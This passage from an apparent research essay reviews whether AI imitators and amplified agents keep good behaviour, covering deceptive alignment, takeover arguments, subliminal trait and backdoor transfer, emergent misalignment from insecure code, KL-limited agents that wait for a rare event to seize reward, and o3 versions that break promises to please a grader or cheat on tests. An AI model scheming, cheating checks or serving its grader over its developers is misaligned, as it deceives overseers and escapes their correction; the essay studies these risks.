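A commenter thought such a model might manage because each token it writes can carry the result of one computation into the next, so the number of consecutive steps has no fixed limit. With suitable training, it might learn to write explanations that it could absorb quickly, and to try another when one failed. Automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra, since the model would already know most of the relevant mathematics. Another commenter pointed to work that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a second network turns a document directly into changes to a model's internal numbers. Byrnes did not consider this the kind of learning he meant.

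His argument is persuasive about a single model that never changes, though the linear-algebra experiment could still prove him wrong. It is weaker against iterated amplification, which trains a new agent in every round. A team of copies might work out only what a matrix is and how to multiply two of them. If the next agent learned this during distillation, its copies could go on to the following chapter. Each team would then need to make only a little progress with what its members already understood, and ordinary training would make the lasting changes. Fixed copies may not be able to make even that much progress on a really new subject. Zhu and Christiano were arguing about a similar question when they compared ten minutes of a scientist's time with a week.

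## Whether good behaviour survives imperfect copying

In 2018, Yudkowsky left open the question of how fast alignment degrades as an imitation becomes less exact. Researchers can now begin to study this because rough imitators of people exist. The theoretical argument has also continued, and some researchers now hold that even very advanced imitators would probably not endanger humanity.

### The case for safety

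Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an AI that gained total control over humanity and let it die out would be a terrible imitation of anyone. No person has ever gained such control, and very few people who had it would let that happen. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts such an outcome has to justify every step.

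This argument works with an imperfect copy, as long as it is good enough to exclude a single enormous error. But a very rare departure from human behaviour hardly lowers a training score, as Yudkowsky's example of the planted messages showed, and an observer might not notice it until the takeover had begun. The argument therefore depends on whether there is any reason to expect an imitator to contain such a departure, and Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that it might.

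Two objections come from Yudkowsky. In 2008 he argued that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part making those decisions could predict best by first taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only have seen its choices affect the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of its situation leaves out any effect on the outside world, so it would have no reason to look for one. In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that a system able to simulate a person making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan inside a simulation has no effect unless something carries it out.

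Another objection comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator of human text concludes that it is a character in a tale about an AI takeover. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can't write takeover plans that work, so a good imitator of an author wouldn't either.

These arguments are about what happens inside an accurate imitator. Christiano, Hubinger and David Krueger described imitators that act differently from the person in situations where the training data didn't show what the person would do, so their arguments matter more to the 2018 debate.

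Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings were producing its data. These beings would match human behaviour for a long time so that they could insert a well-timed mistake. He considers this possible but not likely for the systems people will actually build. Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would need a rule for choosing which world to imitate. A predictor that favours simple explanations could use that rule directly, without the beings.

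In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a model that has its own aim, behaves well during training so that training won't change that aim, and pursues it afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involve reinforcement learning. One of their two objections to extending the examples to imitators is that nothing an imitator learns requires part of it to see itself as persisting from one training step to the next. This objection seems less convincing for language models, because their training text includes many descriptions of how developers train language models.

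Their second objection is stronger. To pass as human, the model must also contain a part that predicts what the person would do. During training, the scheming part only decides whether to output that prediction, and it always does. Gradient descent could replace the scheming part with a constant and use its parameters for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

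### Plans without limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised the worry that applies most directly to inexact copies. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should learn something like the process behind them, including planning, but it probably won't learn that process exactly. The person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model may learn to plan without that limit.

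Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like optimal planning. Suppose an office manager orders a month's supply of paper at a time. A model that had learned to secure the paper supply forever would order far more, and the error would show up immediately in a comparison with her records. They also argue that a model that planned like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. If the correct model is only a small change away, training will probably make that change.

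The reply works less well for limits that never affected a choice in the data. If the manager never had the chance to buy a paper mill, her orders don't show whether she would have declined. Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that mistakes in imitating a person might be relatively harmless, and that developers might be able to rule out models that plan.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about a related danger. He thought an AI that imitated a record of what he would do if he were trying to be nice would be more likely to end up predicting the physical process that produced the record than to learn to be nice in general. Real records contain mistakes, and training favours a model that predicts those too. For example, if a careless editor sometimes files sarcastic replies under "kind", a kind model will predict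 the file's contents less accurately than a model of how the file is produced, which will also predict whatever an intruder would put there.

But he rejected Yudkowsky's comparison of training to natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He compared it to animal breeding instead. He thought people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely keep those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people ran the breeding, it might not fail until abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

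### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central experiment with freely available models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded badly formatted answers and trained a student, another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions.

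The students often came to name the teacher's animal as their favourite. The effect was larger for politicians. One model named Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers after control training, but in about 78 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a trait from those of a control teacher, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5. A more powerful distinguisher might do better, but inspecting the outputs would not have revealed the trait here.

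The effect varied a good deal. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and one of the three models showed almost no effect.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy and then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on answers of this kind reached 59.8 per cent in the most favourable set-up, while a control student stayed at 26.6 per cent, about the level of the original model. Backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, can also pass to the student. But when the student was a different model from the teacher, it scored 9.8 per cent before training and 9.5 per cent after. Cloud and colleagues had also found no transfer between different base models.

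A short calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same internal numbers, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each internal number. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

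δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training inputs are about. If the two begin with different numbers, there is no such guarantee. (The calculation covers only small changes to the internal numbers, while the animal-loving teachers got their trait from written instructions.)

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights fixed and learning a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the student seeing the same opening instructions in the test as in training. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the same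 instructions and in 12.9 per cent with none. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues couldn't investigate because OpenAI doesn't give details of its fine-tuning procedure.

In these experiments, training on outputs sometimes reproduced dispositions that the outputs didn't reveal, but only if the models shared an origin. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that training for X can bring in an unwanted Y, but also gives some support to the hope that a trustworthy agent's dispositions could survive distillation. In iterated amplification, developers could train each agent from a copy of the previous one, so both good and bad traits might pass down the series. The first agent wouldn't inherit a person's traits this way, because a person and a neural network don't share a starting point. The survival of a fondness for pandas through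 one round of copying is also only weak evidence that good intentions would survive a hundred rounds.

### Learning from insecure code

A flaw in one narrow kind of output can come with much wider changes in behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained well-behaved language models on answers containing insecure code. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. It did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

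The code in the educational version was insecure too, so the models seem to have learned something about the kind of agent that gives a user insecure code without saying so.

Security holes are often ordinary mistakes, yet training on them produced behaviour that looks malign. This counts against Christiano's hope that his imitators' mistakes would be benign. An agent that copies demonstrations containing many such mistakes may learn worse behaviour than carelessness.

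The experiment also lends some support to the commenter who argued in 2018 that an imitator with disguised malice would differ greatly from an honest person. These models changed in many ways at once, which made the problem easier to notice. But Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, so the experiment doesn't test the case Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about, an imitator that learns from good examples and gets some details wrong.

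### Which mistakes a student inherits

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker one that makes mistakes. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, and measured

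share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60 and recover none of the gap.

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median over 22 language tasks was about 25 per cent. It rose to nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's.

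The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, but these students often agreed more than that. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

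This supports Christiano's view that errors need not build up from round to round, since a round of training can remove some. However, the students could correct their supervisors because earlier training had already given them a lot of knowledge about the tasks. The results were particularly poor on predicting which of two answers people would prefer, the task closest to an overseer's work. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and may therefore copy human errors more easily.

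They also tried a short chain of students. In chess, a small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. The same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences. The chain resembles the loop of iterated amplification, but it had only three rounds of training, each puzzle had a correct solution, and no supervisor worked with copies of itself.

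Later theory deals with which errors pass to the student. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), earlier researchers had explained the students' gains by their inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of linear student. Divide the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, Pe, and a part it cannot, Qe. Then

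supervisor's squared error = |Pe|² + |Qe|²

student's squared error = |Pe|² + A,

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

So, as Yudkowsky had suspected, developers cannot predict what the next agent will inherit just by knowing the value of D, his measure of imperfection. The formula also implies that a student able to represent everything inherits every error, so it is doubtful that the encouraging trend with size would continue if the students had unlimited data.

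Unfamiliar tasks add to the difficulty, and the loop produces new tasks in every round. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak supervisors vary more in quality on data unlike their training data. It proposes using several supervisors and having the student model learn how much weight to give each. The student typically gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told how well any of them performed. This would help less in an amplified system, because its helpers are all copies of one agent.

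### Searching for reward near an imitator

Developers of language models, like Christiano in his plan, follow imitation with training by reward. They often limit how far the agent may stray from the imitator it started as. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖β) = sum over actions a of π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and β(a) is the probability that the imitator does. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do with probability p, the divergence is −ln p. A limit of 10 therefore lets it always do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times.

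*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* identifies the danger that an agent within the permitted distance of the imitator might take an action the person would never take. The agent would then be infinitely far from the person by the same measure.

The researchers proved a general result about an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives simpler models more weight. For each such model, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and pursues reward from then on, so existing data cannot distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the imitator must give the second model noticeable weight. An agent can then wait for the event and collect nearly the maximum reward with little KL divergence from the imitator. More data helps extremely slowly, because there will always be some simple event that has never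 happened.

This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's confidence in plain imitation. A model that acts like a person until a special moment and then acts optimally may be too improbable to matter when the imitator acts alone, but it could still be probable enough for an optimiser to exploit.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral illustrated part of the theory. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the agent's reward depended on how positive the replies were. When its divergence from the original imitator was limited to 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program treated each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence.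 GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the original imitator over this agent 88.7 per cent of the time, and 84.7 per cent of the time even when the agent's limit was 10.

The experiment supports the claim, made by both Carey and Yudkowsky, that a system searching for high scores will leave the range of normal human behaviour, although silence is a fairly harmless failure and the ideal imitator is far from any real network. Limiting total variation distance instead is worse, because the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise the reward, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the person.

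### Siding with the grader

Reward training can also change whose wishes a model acts on. This is hard to detect, because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, without any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

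| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The late version followed much more closely whatever it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared, with some variation, across 14 coding tests that measured only style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks.

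Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Here too, narrow training had wider effects, since the tests of the model's loyalty didn't involve the cheating it had practised.

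Christiano had predicted something close to this in 2022, when he wrote that training would favour models that predict the process generating their losses. The results also support Yudkowsky's warning that a system trained for approval may learn to pursue the approval itself. They are weaker evidence against Christiano's own plan, which relies on a more capable overseer than this grader. A grader that reliably rewarded honesty would usually have got honest behaviour from the late version of o3, at least while the model believed it was being graded. o3 was also never a faithful copy of a trusted person, so the experiment can't show how much of such a person's honesty would have survived the same training.
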